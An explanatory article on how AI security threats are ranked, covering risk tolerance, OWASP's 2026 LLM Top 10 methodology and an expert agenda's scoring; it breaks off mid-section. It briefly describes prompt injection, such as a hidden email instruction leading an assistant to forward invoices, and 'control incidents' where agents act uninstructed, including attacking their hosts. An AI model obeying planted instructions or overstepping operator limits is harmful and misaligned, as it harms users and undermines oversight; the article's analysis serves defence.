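# How AI security practitioners rank threats, and why their rankings differ

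## What it means to rank AI security threats

AI security is the part of computer security that covers attacks on AI systems, attacks that people carry out with AI, and harm that AI systems cause without an attacker. Its practitioners are people whose jobs include securing AI systems or deciding how to secure them. Some work at companies that have bought an AI tool, some in government, and some at frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models.

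Nearly all AI security practitioners face more threats than they have the time and money to address. For example, if a bank gives its staff an AI assistant, the assistant might leak customer records or obey instructions that a fraudster has hidden in an email. Its code might include a sabotaged software package. Criminals may also be cloning the chief executive's voice. One small team usually has to deal with all of these threats, so it ranks them and starts at the top. A few rankings are public, like the top-ten lists of the security community OWASP. Most are in an internal table called a risk register, which has a row for each thing that could go wrong and a column for its priority.

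Competent practitioners who look at the same facts often rank threats differently. They may disagree about how likely an attack is, which better evidence could in principle resolve. They may also agree on every number but still rank the threats differently because one of them will accept a risk that the other won't.

### What "AI security" covers

The term "AI security" covers four jobs, and few people do all of them: protecting AI systems from attackers, protecting the assets of the companies that develop them, defending everyone against attackers who use AI, and containing AI that itself acts harmfully.

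Attacks on AI systems have been studied the longest. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies them for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes much of the standard guidance on computer security. According to the OECD's summary, the main types of attack on predictive AI are evasion (altering an input so that the model makes a wrong prediction), poisoning (corrupting its training data) and attacks on privacy. For AI that generates text or images, the paper adds several more, including supply-chain attacks and prompt injection.

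Prompt injection is text or other input that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. The attacker can enter it directly, or indirectly by planting it where the model will later read it, such as on a web page or in an email. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no built-in boundary between them. For example, an assistant that summarises an inbox might read an email with a hidden instruction to forward the latest invoices to a stranger, and follow it.

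How much that matters depends on what the assistant can do. A chatbot that only writes text will produce a bad summary, but an AI agent, which takes actions through tools, such as browsing, running code or sending email, can send the invoices. An agent typically consists of at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that connects the model to its tools, according to *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Agents now get much of the official attention. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft new edition of its attack taxonomy that concentrates on them, with comments open until December 18.

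In recent US security guidance, including the title of the agencies' document, "SI" (superintelligence) covers the AI systems that companies are training and using today. President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond any human's.

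Practitioners worry most about protecting a developer's model weights, the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor it, and train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developer can't disable a stolen copy the way it can change a leaked password.

Attackers who use AI are a separate threat because their targets need not contain any AI. A hospital with no AI system still has to deal with criminals who use a model to find flaws in its software. According to the consultancy KPMG, NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, a voluntary guide, has three parts: "Secure" for protecting AI systems, "Thwart" for resisting attackers who use AI, and "Defend" for using AI in one's own defence.

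That division has no separate category for an AI that misbehaves without an attacker behind it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for the field based on interviews and a workshop with experts, uses a wider boundary that includes agents attacking the infrastructure that hosts them. NIST, NSA and CISA have since named such events "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. A control incident is defined by its source, an AI system, while an ordinary cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, a computer system. One event can therefore be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being told to.

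In defining a control incident, the agencies treat an action that results from prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction. If two agents made the same unauthorised payment, one because of prompt injection and the other without being tricked, only the second would count as the primary cause of a control incident. Two rankings labelled "AI security" may therefore cover different things, even before anyone estimates probabilities. For example, a security chief who regards malfunctions as the engineering department's problem will leave them out. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 400 participants that May, includes both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

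### Likelihood, impact and expected loss

A threat is a way that someone or something could cause harm to or through an AI system. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can use. For example, theft of the weights by a rival is a threat, and a storage server whose administrators all share one password is a vulnerability. The distinction matters for ranking because a severe vulnerability may remain for years in a system that no one wants to attack. Security teams often work from severity scores, which are numbers or labels for how bad a vulnerability is and may not reflect how likely anyone is to use it. To estimate likelihood, teams can use the incident record, meaning the public databases of reported vulnerabilities and harms, but these contain only what somebody noticed and chose to report.

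Likelihood is the probability that a harmful event happens in some period, usually a year. Impact is the size of the loss if it does. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the opening chapter of its framework for managing AI risks, defines risk as a composite of the two. The commonest way to combine them is to multiply:

expected loss = probability of the event in a year × loss if it happens

In *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, another NIST publication, Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025) use the same formula and call the result risk exposure. It is an average over many years, or over many similar companies in one year. A single company in a single year pays either nothing or the whole amount. The average predicts small, frequent losses fairly well. It is a poor guide to tail risk, the risk of rare events with very large losses, because a company that goes bankrupt in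 year three has no later low-loss years to bring its average down.

Many organisations rate risks as "low", "moderate" or "high" instead of using numbers. Quinn and colleagues point out that numbers can be sorted even when they are close together, while a list of risks all marked "Very High" has no order. But AI risks are hard to quantify. NIST lists several reasons, including a lack of agreed measurement methods, laboratory results that may not carry over to real use, and systems whose inner workings are hard to inspect. It adds that failing to measure a risk implies neither that the risk is high nor that it is low. People who have to fill in a risk register anyway will guess, and their guesses tend to look as reliable as the other entries.

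### Responses, residual risk and tolerance

An organisation that finds a risk can accept, transfer, mitigate (reduce) or avoid it, according to NIST's glossary entry for *risk response*. The bank with the AI assistant could avoid the risk of forwarded invoices by never letting the assistant send email. It could mitigate the risk by having an employee approve each message. It could transfer part of the risk to an insurer, although Quinn and colleagues observe that insurance pays money but doesn't bring back customers' trust. Or it could accept the risk and keep watch. Most organisations combine these responses.

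Whatever risk remains afterwards is residual risk. Quinn and colleagues treat ignoring a risk as passively accepting it, not as a fifth choice. Similarly, they consider a company that runs out of money before dealing with an unacceptable risk to have implicitly accepted that risk and, at least temporarily, loosened its own standard. They write that many incidents became notorious because senior leaders did not know that managers below them were accepting serious risks.

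The amount of residual risk an organisation will accept is usually called its risk tolerance, which NIST defines as its "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". NIST's framework can help organisations prioritise risks, but it "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Law, industry norms and an organisation's own priorities and resources may all influence the level, and where no established guideline exists, NIST tells organisations to define a reasonable one themselves. NIST does say that development and deployment should stop where severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until someone can manage the risk sufficiently, but it puts no figure on "catastrophic". Two companies could therefore both follow this guidance, and one would ship a product that the other blocks. Some frontier developers have since published their own limits.

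That wording dates from 2023 and may change. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary, and in August 2026 NIST still listed a revision as in progress. The White House had asked the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, but none of those requests concerns the passage on tolerance. NIST has also begun a companion guide for operators of critical infrastructure, with a concept note in April 2026, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

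Quinn and colleagues distinguish risk appetite from risk tolerance, though people often use the terms as synonyms. Appetite is the broad attitude that senior leaders set for the whole organisation, such as "We move fast with new products but we do not gamble with the company", if possible with a range of numbers attached. Tolerance turns that attitude into acceptable levels for particular risks, such as "At most a 0.5% chance per year of losing more than $20 million", which practitioners can check a threat against. Usage varies even within NIST, whose glossary defines tolerance in one place as acceptable variation in performance and in another as readiness to bear the risk that remains after a response. So when two practitioners dispute whether something is "within tolerance", one may mean the risk before protective measures and the other the risk after.

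A tolerance still doesn't tell anyone how to spend a limited budget. Quinn and colleagues describe four methods:

- Fiscal: list the risks from most to least impactful and pay for responses down the list until the money runs out.
- Algorithmic: calculate costs and benefits by formula and follow the result mechanically.
- Operational: choose according to leaders' preferences, the organisation's mission and the feelings of customers or shareholders.
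- Forced ranking: score each risk on several weighted business factors, and pick the order that gets the most benefit from the available resources.

They don't recommend any of these over the others and expect most organisations to mix them. They also say that the top priority need not be the risk with the largest exposure. A company might accept a risk near the end of a financial quarter to protect its profit figures, but treat the same risk fully in better times.

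### A worked example with two threats

Suppose a company has trained its own AI model and faces two threats. A leak of customer data has a 30% chance of happening each year and would cost $1 million. Theft of the model has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $25 million. For simplicity, each happens at most once a year and always costs the amount given. The company can halve the chance of a leak for $50,000 and halve the chance of a theft for $100,000.

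| Way of ranking | Data leak | Model theft | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | 30% × $1 million = $300,000 | 1% × $25 million = $250,000 | Leak |
| Expected yearly loss if the theft has a 2% chance | $300,000 | 2% × $25 million = $500,000 | Theft |
| Limit: at most a 0.5% yearly chance of losing over $20 million | Cannot cause such a loss | 1%, twice the limit | Theft |
| Expected loss avoided per dollar spent | $150,000 ÷ $50,000 = $3 | $125,000 ÷ $100,000 = $1.25 | Leak |

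The estimated yearly chance of theft only has to exceed 1.2%, where the two expected losses are equal, for the theft to rank first. Hardly anyone can estimate a rare event that precisely, and experience doesn't help much. A company with a 1% yearly chance of theft has an 82% chance of going twenty years without one, and at 2% the chance is still 67%, so twenty years without a theft is only weak evidence for the lower figure. With leaks, at 30% a year, the company would see about three in a decade and would soon find out if its estimate was badly wrong. Practitioners who disagree about the theft have to argue from indirect evidence, such as who might want the model and how far hired testers got when they tried to steal it.

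The limit puts the theft first without changing any estimate. This makes sense for a company with $20 million in the bank, since one theft would bankrupt it. A company with billions can absorb the loss and has more reason to rank by the average. But the limit would also allow a 10% chance of losing $19 million, although that threat's expected loss is $1.9 million a year, several times that of either threat in the table. A sensible company would probably consider both the limit and the average, but it would still have to decide what to do when they conflict.

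The two approaches conflict when the company has $100,000 to spend. Someone who wants to avoid the most loss per dollar halves the leak risk and keeps the other $50,000, which leaves the chance of theft at twice the limit. Someone who starts from the limit spends everything on halving the chance of theft to exactly 0.5% and has nothing left for the leak. Both can defend their choice using the same table. With $150,000, the company can pay for both, so the conflict disappears. A threat with a larger expected loss can also rank lower because it costs more to reduce. If the chance of theft were 2%, halving it would avoid $2.50 of loss per dollar, still less than the $3 for the leak. Halving the theft risk avoids more loss per dollar only when the chance of theft is above 2.4%.

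These figures count only the company's losses. If thieves used the stolen model for fraud that cost strangers another $50 million, the theft's expected loss would rise to $750,000 a year. If each leak also cost the customers $2 million, the leak's expected loss would rise to $900,000 a year and it would again rank above the theft. NIST's account of risk includes harm to individuals, communities and society. In companies, the decision normally belongs to what Quinn and colleagues call the risk owner, the person or unit that has the authority to decide and bears the loss. The risk owner need not run the system: a cloud provider may operate an application while the risk belongs to the business unit whose data passes through it. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced draft guidance on stating technology risks, including AI risks, in financial, mission and reputational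 terms, so that executives can compare them with the other risks they manage. These terms describe effects on the organisation, so a stranger's loss is likely to count mainly as a lawsuit, a fine or damage to the organisation's reputation.

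## OWASP's 2026 list: practitioners' votes against recorded incidents

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on building secure software. Its best-known document is a list of the ten most critical risks to web applications. OWASP's publications have no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline, according to Respan's *owasp llm top 10* (2026). A company that sells an AI product may therefore have to answer questions in OWASP's order, even if its own risk register uses a different one.

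Since 2023 OWASP has also published a Top 10 for LLM Applications, meaning software built on large language models. The third edition came out in early August 2026. The earlier rankings were based only on practitioners' judgement, but for this one the project also counted recorded incidents. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it came twelfth by number of incidents.

### How OWASP made the list

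The project's leaders gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. They built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a category, which could sort 6,639 of the records, or 86%. The rest had too little detail. In the final ranking, the practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters and the recorded incidents for one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the leaders reasoned that one noisy year of data should not override the collective judgement of practitioners, but that a one-quarter weight is enough to move an entry "by a tier" where the vote and the data differ widely.

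OWASP's web list relies much more on data. OWASP (2017) decided that data would determine eight of the ten entries in that list's 2017 edition. The current web edition uses data on more than 2.8 million applications, according to Respan. Such data can be used to estimate what share of applications has a given flaw. The LLM incidents don't allow a similar estimate, because nobody knows how many LLM applications were running or how many attacks on them failed. However, Miessler, writing as an OWASP project leader in *owasp top 10 lists are art not science*, says that the test data companies submit are badly skewed towards the flaws that their business and training lead them to look for.

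| 2026 | Entry | 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Confidential data reaching people or places it shouldn't |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | More tools, permissions or autonomy than the task needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Compromised models, datasets or software packages from outside |
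| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Tampering with data that the model learns from or looks up |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Unlimited use that causes outages or huge bills, or lets someone copy the model |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Wrong output that a person or program acts on |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Leaks of instructions and other text hidden from the user (formerly "system prompt leakage") |
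| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the search systems that fetch documents for a model |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Other software using the model's output without checking it |

Unbounded consumption climbed furthest, by four places, and excessive agency rose three. Both have a lot to do with agents, since one request to an agent can set off hundreds of paid operations, and an agent with too many permissions can do real damage. Improper output handling fell five places, the largest drop, even though OWASP widened what the entry covers. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP tool, told ReversingLabs that it fell only because everything above it had become more urgent. The list ranks risks relative to one another, so an entry can drop while the danger stays the same or grows.

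### Hundreds of voters or about 29?

OWASP credits the list to "hundreds of AI security experts" on its download page (OWASP, 2026) and also mentions contributions from hundreds in the press release announcing it (OWASP, 2026), but gives no number of votes in either. Rock Lambros, who led the 2026 edition with OWASP's Steve Wilson, writes in RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026) that the expert side of the comparison was "a survey of roughly 29 practitioners".

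These statements are compatible if hundreds of people helped write, review and discuss the document and about 29 filled in the survey. That is the most likely reading, since Lambros is describing his own project and had no reason to understate the number. But several accounts of the list don't distinguish contributors from survey respondents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), for example, explains the weighting by saying that one year of data shouldn't override hundreds of practitioners.

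Because of the weights, the number of voters determines how much each one influenced the ranking. If 29 people voted, each had as much influence as nearly 700 incidents. If 300 did, each had as much as about 66. With only 29 voters, a few different volunteers could have changed the order, though a group that small can still be well informed, perhaps better informed than 300 people who answer an online poll. People who volunteer for an OWASP survey also probably aren't typical of everyone who secures AI systems.

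### The two gaps, and Cohen's kappa

Prompt injection would have missed the top ten if the ranking had used only recorded incidents. The project evidently counted at least twelve categories, more than it published. Misinformation, unlike prompt injection, ranked near the top by incidents but near the bottom in the vote, and it ended up seventh.

Lambros summarises the agreement between the vote and the incidents as a Cohen's kappa of 0.20, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how often two judges put the same items in the same categories, with an allowance for the matches that chance would produce anyway:

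κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Suppose the vote and the incidents each split ten threats into a top five and a bottom five, and three threats are in both top fives. Three must then be in both bottom fives, so the two splits match on six of the ten. Random splits would match on five on average, so kappa is (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.20, the same as the reported figure. Lambros doesn't explain how the project turned its rankings into categories, so this split is only an illustration.

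The reported interval does show how little the kappa figure rests on. If the top fives had four threats in common instead of three, kappa would be 0.6, and with two in common it would be −0.2. The range between those values covers slightly more than the reported interval. The interval is wide because the comparison involves perhaps a dozen categories, and classifying another ten thousand incidents would probably do little to narrow it.

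So the data are compatible with both no agreement beyond chance and moderate agreement, as Lambros points out. He adds that reporting 0.20 without the interval would suggest a precision "nobody has earned". Kappa also can't show which side is right, since two judges can agree perfectly and both be wrong. A low kappa may only mean that the judges were judging different things.

### How prompt injection stayed first

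OWASP's weights alone don't explain why prompt injection came first. As an illustration, not OWASP's method, averaging the ranks with those weights would give prompt injection, first in the vote and twelfth by incidents, a score of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75, where lower is better. An entry ranked second on both would score 2, and sensitive information disclosure, where the vote and the incidents agree closely, was probably near that. An entry ranked third in the vote would also beat prompt injection if it ranked fifth or better by incidents. Averaged ranks would therefore probably have put prompt injection second or third.

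OWASP may have averaged scores instead of ranks, which would preserve the size of each lead. Suppose prompt injection scored 100 out of 100 in the vote and 5 for incidents, while sensitive information disclosure scored 65 and 90. Prompt injection would come out ahead, with a weighted total of 76.25 to 71.25. In general, a threat that trails on incidents stays ahead overall if its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit on incidents, so a large lead in the vote would have been enough to keep prompt injection ahead.

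The other possibility is that the leaders looked at the result, decided that the incident count understated prompt injection, and left it on top. Invicti comes close to describing this when it says prompt injection kept first place despite the data mainly because defences had succeeded.

The accounts by ReversingLabs, Invicti and Respan give the weights but no formula, though they contain two hints that OWASP used scores. ReversingLabs reports that the balance between vote and data determines every final place, so the top place is not an exception. Invicti and Respan both describe the misinformation gap as the widest on the list, although prompt injection's two ranks are eleven places apart. That description makes sense if OWASP measured gaps in scores, since a gap of more than eleven places would require the project to have ranked well over a dozen categories.

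### Why are there so few recorded prompt injections?

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation for the low number of recorded incidents: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, because precautions reduce other dangers too. A city with strict fire rules has fewer fires, for example, but it still needs the rules.

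But Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, and that prompt injection is now as unavoidable as death and taxes. If he is right, the low count can't be due mainly to better models. It would have to come from protections around the model, such as limits on what it can access. Those limits keep an injection from doing enough damage for anyone to report, but they don't prevent the injection itself.

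Lambros prefers a different explanation, that the databases suit other kinds of flaw. The incident data come from CVE, the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities; GitHub's security advisories; the open-source database OSV; and AIAAIC, which collects incidents and controversies involving AI. A CVE entry describes a particular flaw in a particular version of a product. But a model that follows a planted instruction is following instructions as its makers intended, only from an untrustworthy source. There may be no faulty version to name or patch to release, and the vendor often denies that anything is broken.

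Independent evidence supports part of this. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention LLM components. Two people independently labelled a random 100 of those that affected LLM-related packages, using the categories of OWASP's 2025 list, and their labels agreed well (kappa 0.76). Supply chain applied to 44 advisories, excessive agency to 20, prompt injection to 18, and sensitive information disclosure and unbounded consumption to 17 each. A different sample could easily have reordered the four categories between 17 and 20, but prompt injection was clearly not near the bottom.

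That result is hard to reconcile with twelfth place, especially as GitHub's advisories were among OWASP's sources. It also suggests that vulnerability databases can record prompt injection when the injected text reaches an ordinary software bug, which has a version number and a fix.

Labelling may account for much of the difference. Shifat and colleagues allowed several labels per advisory. In one case, an attacker's prompt changed the input to a tool, nothing checked that input, and the system passed it to a component that executed it. That case counts as prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency. Of the 18 prompt injection advisories, at least 13 also had one of the other two labels. If OWASP's classifiers had to choose a single category for each incident, they would have counted many injections under other categories.

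OWASP's own diagram supports the idea that incident records undercount prompt injection. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) describes how the diagram arranges the ten entries in rings, with ways into a system on the outside, amplifiers such as excessive agency in the middle and final impacts at the centre. People tend to report impacts. A company that finds its customer records on the internet knows it has had a leak, but may never learn that the leak began with a prompt injection in an email. Prompt injection looks much more common when someone traces incidents back to their origin. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reviewed security failures involving agents and found that prompt injection connected most of them.

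The mix of databases probably explains much of the misinformation gap too. Shifat and colleagues found no misinformation in their 100 advisories, as one would expect, since a wrong answer isn't a flaw in a software package. Most of the misinformation incidents in OWASP's data must then have come from AIAAIC, the database of AI harms. If so, the entry's rank depends on the ratio of AIAAIC records to vulnerability database records in the project's data, and that ratio doesn't depend on how dangerous misinformation is.

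The voters may also have undervalued misinformation. Invicti argues that many teams still think of chatbots, where a person reads the answer, but a model's output may now trigger a tool or go straight into production code. In its example, an assistant reports a critical vulnerability that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. Or perhaps voters don't regard wrong answers as a security problem when no attacker is involved.

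Finally, familiarity may have led the experts to misjudge prompt injection, which is the problem the field is best known for and has topped every edition of the list. Some experts also have a commercial interest in the subject. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, reminds readers that Wilson is chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company.

Not all experts put it first, either. In January 2024 the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a small research group, published its own top ten, drawn from 81 risks it had found by analysing how a language model is built and used. It put "recursive pollution" first, in which models' mistakes end up in the data used to train later models. Prompt manipulation came fifth. Recursive pollution needs no attacker, so Berryville was partly ranking a different set of things.

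The vote and the count may measure different things. A count of incidents reflects how often a threat causes reported harm, and a three-hour nuisance and a stolen customer database each add one to it. Voters presumably also considered how severe the harm could be. A rare but damaging threat would therefore rank higher in the vote than in the count, even if voters were fully informed and the incident records were complete.

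### Can anyone test the defence explanation?

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, identified a general problem with such arguments in *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016). Although a break-in shows that a system is insecure, no observation can show that a system is secure, because a successful attack may come tomorrow. So nobody can refute the claim that a particular defence is necessary. If a company goes without it for ten years and nothing happens, a believer can say that the company was lucky. New evidence can therefore add to the list of required defences but never shorten it. Herley argued that if no evidence can show that a defence is unnecessary, there is no systematic way to rank defences either.

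Under the defence explanation as it stands, the incident data don't test the ranking. Invicti takes few recorded injections as a sign that "the defenses are working", but many recorded injections would also have justified first place.

A narrower claim can be tested, however. "Defences against prompt injection are necessary" is the sort of claim Herley had in mind. "Defences prevent most of the successful injections that would otherwise happen in a year" is a claim about rates, and it could turn out to be false. The public databases can't settle it, because they leave out the attacks that defences stopped. It would take other data:

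- Records of blocked attempts. If defences explain the low count, companies should be stopping large numbers of serious attacks. If there are few attempts to stop, attackers aren't very interested yet. These records would miss any attack that the defences failed to recognise.
- Comparisons of well and poorly defended systems with similar tools and data. The poorly defended ones should suffer more. Someone would have to monitor both equally closely, since careful teams also notice and report more of what happens to them.
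- Decoys. Researchers could give agents fake customer records and no protection, let them read real email and websites, and count how often a stranger's instructions take them over.

The decoys would be the clearest test. If attackers left most of them alone for a year, defence would be an unlikely reason for the low count. If attackers took them over within days, OWASP's explanation would be much more plausible, though poor labelling could still account for part of the gap. The results would hold only for a while, since attackers may not have started using prompt injection yet, but practitioners could repeat the test every year.

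### Spending where vote and incidents agree

For people who need to set a budget before anyone runs such tests, Lambros recommends spending first where the vote and the incidents agree, because he regards them as two independent lines of evidence. Where they disagree, he thinks either OWASP has defined the category badly or the evidence is lagging, and he considers neither a reason to spend first. He would then adjust these priorities to the organisation's own exposure, which he trusts more than any published ranking.

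By this rule, the money would go first to sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. In OWASP's press release, Michael Bargury of the agent security company Zenity says expert opinion and incident records match most clearly on excessive agency. To address it, the list mostly advises giving agents fewer permissions, but Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that restricting an agent also limits its ability to find and repair its own security gaps.

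The rule probably gives too much weight to agreement. Two random orderings of the same threats will, on average, put one threat in the same place, so one or two matches are weak evidence when the overall kappa may be zero. The votes also aren't fully independent of the incident records, since voters read about incidents in the news. And even if the two agree on how serious a threat is, a company can't infer from that how much of the risk its spending will remove.

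Giving prompt injection a lower priority in the budget may be less risky than it seems, because money spent on limiting excessive agency also provides some protection against it. Lambros recommends limiting what a model can access because this helps whether prompt injection really ranks first or twelfth. An assistant that can open only one customer's record can leak only that record, whether someone tricked it or it made a mistake.

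The rule works worst for new threats. They have few recorded incidents or none, so experts who take one seriously will always disagree with the data, and companies that follow the rule will wait. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the risks on OWASP's first list were purely theoretical and that this was the first year with enough data to use. A company that followed the rule in 2023 would have had nothing to spend money on. Today it would probably put off defending against instructions hidden in images and audio, an attack that Invicti considers increasingly practical and mostly undefended against.

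Waiting may be sensible if the first incidents do little damage and the company can learn from them. But the first incident of a threat like the model theft in the earlier example could bankrupt the company. For such threats the vote, even if it comes from 29 people, may be the only evidence available in time.

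## One expert panel, two rankings: importance and cost-effectiveness

In July 2026, Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and the research organisation RAND published the agenda *AI Security Priorities*, with co-authors from several other organisations. In it, Gekker and colleagues rank projects that governments, companies or researchers could take on to make AI more secure, rather than threats. They rank the projects once by importance and once by cost-effectiveness. A US strategy for deterring other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI comes first on importance, and an online collection of trusted tools and guidance comes first on cost-effectiveness. Both lists use the same importance ratings from the same 14 experts, so they don't differ because two groups of experts disagreed.

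### How the panel worked

The researchers invited 30 people to be interviewed, held five interviews of about an hour each, and drew up a list of about 60 possible projects. Then 14 people attended a workshop: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They proposed more projects, and the researchers merged duplicates, leaving 68. Participants independently rated the projects' importance from 1 to 5, though they could skip some, and then discussed their reasons in small groups.

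Seven other experts, out of about 20 invited, estimated how much effort each project would take, including money, coordination and organisational difficulty. Finally, two researchers searched public sources from roughly the past five years for existing work on each project. They counted only work large enough to make substantial progress, which excluded student projects and hackathon demonstrations.

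The table shows the ten highest scores on each measure.

| Rank | Importance | Score | Cost-effectiveness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | US deterrence strategy for AI | 46.89 | Resource hub | 2.29 |
| 2 | Sharing government intelligence with AI developers | 46.75 | Auditing protocols for AI companies and systems | 1.74 |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | 1.27 |
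| 4 | Confidential computing | 42.73 | Incident response guidance | 1.00 |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | 41.00 | Risk management framework for AI agents | 0.84 |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships to pay for security | 38.50 | Threat models of AI attacking its own host | 0.65 |
| 7 | Organisations for sharing information on incidents | 37.89 | Protocols for reporting incidents | 0.59 |
| 8 | Auditing protocols for AI companies and systems | 36.83 | Technical security standards | 0.54 |
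| 9 | Tamper-proof hardware for model weights | 35.54 | Analysis of how attack capabilities affect society | 0.53 |
| 10 | Proofs that an AI can't take certain actions | 35.20 | Agreed terminology | 0.51 |

Gekker and colleagues count auditing protocols and the risk management framework for agents in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. The framework's score placed it eleventh on importance, but it moved up to tenth when they merged two information-sharing projects that ranked above it. Their printed cost-effectiveness list leaves out auditing protocols, which had the second-highest score, so readers can't tell from the printed lists alone that auditing did well on both measures.

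Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* describes the cost-effective projects, such as shared resources and incident response practices, as foundational, and says the most important ones tend to need action by large institutions or deep technical research. That description fits the lists, but the calculation behind the rankings explains more of the difference between them.

### What puts a project on the cost-effectiveness list

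The researchers calculated cost-effectiveness with this formula:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The 1 stands for the new project. The researchers had no information about how much each group contributes, so they split the value of solving a problem equally. If four groups already work on it, a new project gets credit for one-fifth of that value.

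The agenda gives importance and cost-effectiveness scores for 20 of the 68 projects, but neither the effort scores nor the counts of existing work. Dividing a project's importance by its cost-effectiveness gives the formula's denominator, which combines the two missing figures. For the resource hub, the denominator is 8.75 ÷ 2.29, or about 3.8. Confidential computing means running software in a sealed-off part of the hardware, so that even someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read the data or model weights in use. Its denominator is 42.73 ÷ 0.02, or roughly 2,000, though it could be anywhere from about 1,700 to 2,850 because 0.02 is rounded. The panel considered confidential computing about five times as important as the hub, but its denominator is several hundred times as large.

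Even if every expert had given confidential computing the highest importance rating, it would not have made the cost-effectiveness list. Its importance would have been 100, but its cost-effectiveness would have been only about 0.05, a tenth of the tenth-place project's score. Among the 20 published projects, the 11 with the smallest denominators are also the 11 with the highest cost-effectiveness. The importance ratings affected the order within that group but not which projects were in it. These 20 projects all scored high on one measure or the other, so the pattern may be weaker across all 68.

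Gekker and colleagues write that existing work had the least influence of the three inputs, so most of the difference in denominators probably comes from effort. If so, the effort scores for the hub and confidential computing must differ by a factor of around a hundred or more, which a plain 1-to-5 scale could not produce. The seven people who estimated effort probably influenced the cost-effectiveness list more than the 14 who rated importance.

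Difficulty lowered scores much less in another survey. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 experts to rate areas of AI reliability and security research from 1 to 5 on importance and on tractability, meaning whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. It scored each area by multiplying the two averages. Confidential computing again rated higher on importance (4.57) than on tractability (3.43), giving a product of 15.7. The top area, research on how new abilities emerge as models grow, scored 21.25. Confidential computing was about a quarter below the top area, whereas in the agenda its cost-effectiveness is about a hundredth of the hub's.

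Neither penalty is obviously right. Some projects surely take a hundred times as much work as others, which two 1-to-5 scales can't capture. The survey's scores are also rough, since only seven people rated confidential computing and three rated the top area's importance. But when effort can vary a hundredfold and importance in practice varies only about fivefold, projects that take little work will fill the top of the list almost regardless of what they achieve.

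The equal shares in the formula are also a crude assumption. Microsoft and OpenAI are already working together on confidential computing for AI, as are Amazon and Anthropic, so a new team of five engineers would probably contribute much less than an equal share. But according to Gekker and colleagues, the field has no common way to verify that secure hardware from different makers works as intended. A small team that developed one might contribute more than its share.

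Effort also depends on who does the work. Gekker and colleagues think one person or a small team could start the resource hub, but only officials in the relevant government posts could realistically lead work on a deterrence strategy. An average effort score doesn't accurately describe the effort for either a volunteer, who couldn't lead that work, or a senior official, for whom it may be part of the job. The cost-effectiveness list is therefore most useful to people with little money or authority, who have to choose among projects that require little of either anyway.

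### One 5 counts as much as ten 4s

The importance scores in the table are not averages of the ratings from 1 to 5. Before averaging, the researchers converted the ratings to a much steeper scale:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted value | −10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

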